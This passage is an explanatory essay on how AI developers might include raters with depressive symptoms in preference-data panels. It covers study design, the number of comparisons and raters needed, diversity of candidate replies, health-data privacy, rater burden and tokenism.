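Repeated sampling can show whether a person's judgments change with their symptoms. Each month, the same raters could complete a symptom questionnaire and compare a set of replies, including some pairs they had seen before. Comparing people with themselves removes the effect of lasting differences in age, income or taste. But the developer would need many raters or a long study, because symptoms often change slowly. Among 108 attentive workers who took both of Ophir and colleagues' surveys, depression scores four months apart correlated at 0.79.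 People whose symptoms get worse may also drop out, which would hide the changes that matter most.

With any design, a developer should ask about current symptoms as well as diagnoses. In *A Snapshot of the Mental Health of Software Professionals* (2023), 126 of 500 participants had moderately severe or severe symptoms of depression. Sixty-eight of them had no record of any mental health disorder, so asking only about diagnoses would have missed more than half of them. Symptom questionnaires can also classify people as depressed who aren't, as they seem to have done with Gauthier and colleagues' data labellers. It would be better to test whether raters' choices change gradually as symptom scores rise than to divide them into depressed and healthy at a single cut-off.

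### How many comparisons a panel needs

Since four picks at β = 0.5 carry only as much information as one at β = 1, halving β quadruples the number of comparisons a developer needs. For a small gap to stand out from an even split by two standard errors, the number of independent picks is about

n = 16 / (β × gap)²

The table assumes a gap of 0.2.

| Choice consistency | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
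| β = 1 | 400 |
| β = 0.89 | About 505 |
| β = 0.5 | 1,600 |

The number of people need not grow as fast. Suppose each rater compares 67 pairs of plain and upbeat replies, as many as the median rater in Community Alignment did, and true gaps vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.5. The developer then needs about 31 raters if β is 1 and about 49 if β is 0.5. Much of the uncertainty comes from differences in taste, which raters' consistency doesn't affect. A developer should therefore recruit more people before asking a few raters for hundreds of extra comparisons.

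A developer learns little from even a large panel if the replies it rates are all alike. Zhang and colleagues found that when models produced sets of four replies in the usual way, only about 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking one model to write four replies with diverse values raised that share to 60%. For a panel of depressed raters, the developer could request replies that differ in tone and in how much they require of the reader. Some replies could also begin with questions about the person's situation, as several of Yoo and colleagues' interviewees wanted.

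### Privacy, burden and tokenism

A company that measures raters' symptoms holds sensitive information about them. EU law treats health data as a special category, and a company generally needs explicit consent or another specific exemption to use it. Consent is less convincing when whoever asks for it also controls the rater's pay. The German development agency GIZ (2026) describes data workers on short contracts whose keystrokes, errors and productivity are monitored in real time. Such workers could reasonably fear losing their next contract if they admitted to depression or heavy drinking.

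A developer could reduce this risk by having an independent research group collect the symptom scores and return only results for large groups. Gauthier and colleagues propose a similar barrier for checks on moderators' stress, where workers would see their own results but employers would not. Removing names is not enough. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes and searched the conversations for personal details, but acknowledge that privacy risks remain because the conversations are so sensitive. Adding depression scores to such a public dataset would be hard to justify. Researchers could test whether symptoms affect ratings in a single study and then delete the scores, so that every developer would not have to screen its workforce.

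The work itself can also be a burden, especially if a panel mostly reads replies about suicide or addiction. In Gauthier and colleagues' US sample, 3 of 19 content moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the 26 other workers. The study can't show that moderation caused the difference, and moderators see far worse material than most raters do. Moderators' hours on distressing content did not reliably predict depression, but a poor workplace culture was linked to more severe symptoms, so limiting hours may not be enough. Raters should be able to skip a topic without losing pay and to talk about what they have read. According to *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), non-disclosure agreements often prevent workers from discussing it, even to get support.

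These drawbacks are hardest to justify if the panel changes nothing. Kirk and colleagues call participation in projects like theirs "thin", because people who give feedback do not usually share in the benefits or profits. A company could recruit a few depressed raters, mention them in its publicity and then pool their picks with thousands of others. To avoid this, the company could say in advance which decisions the panel will affect, such as the default tone of replies to people in low spirits, and later publish what the panel preferred and whether the model changed.
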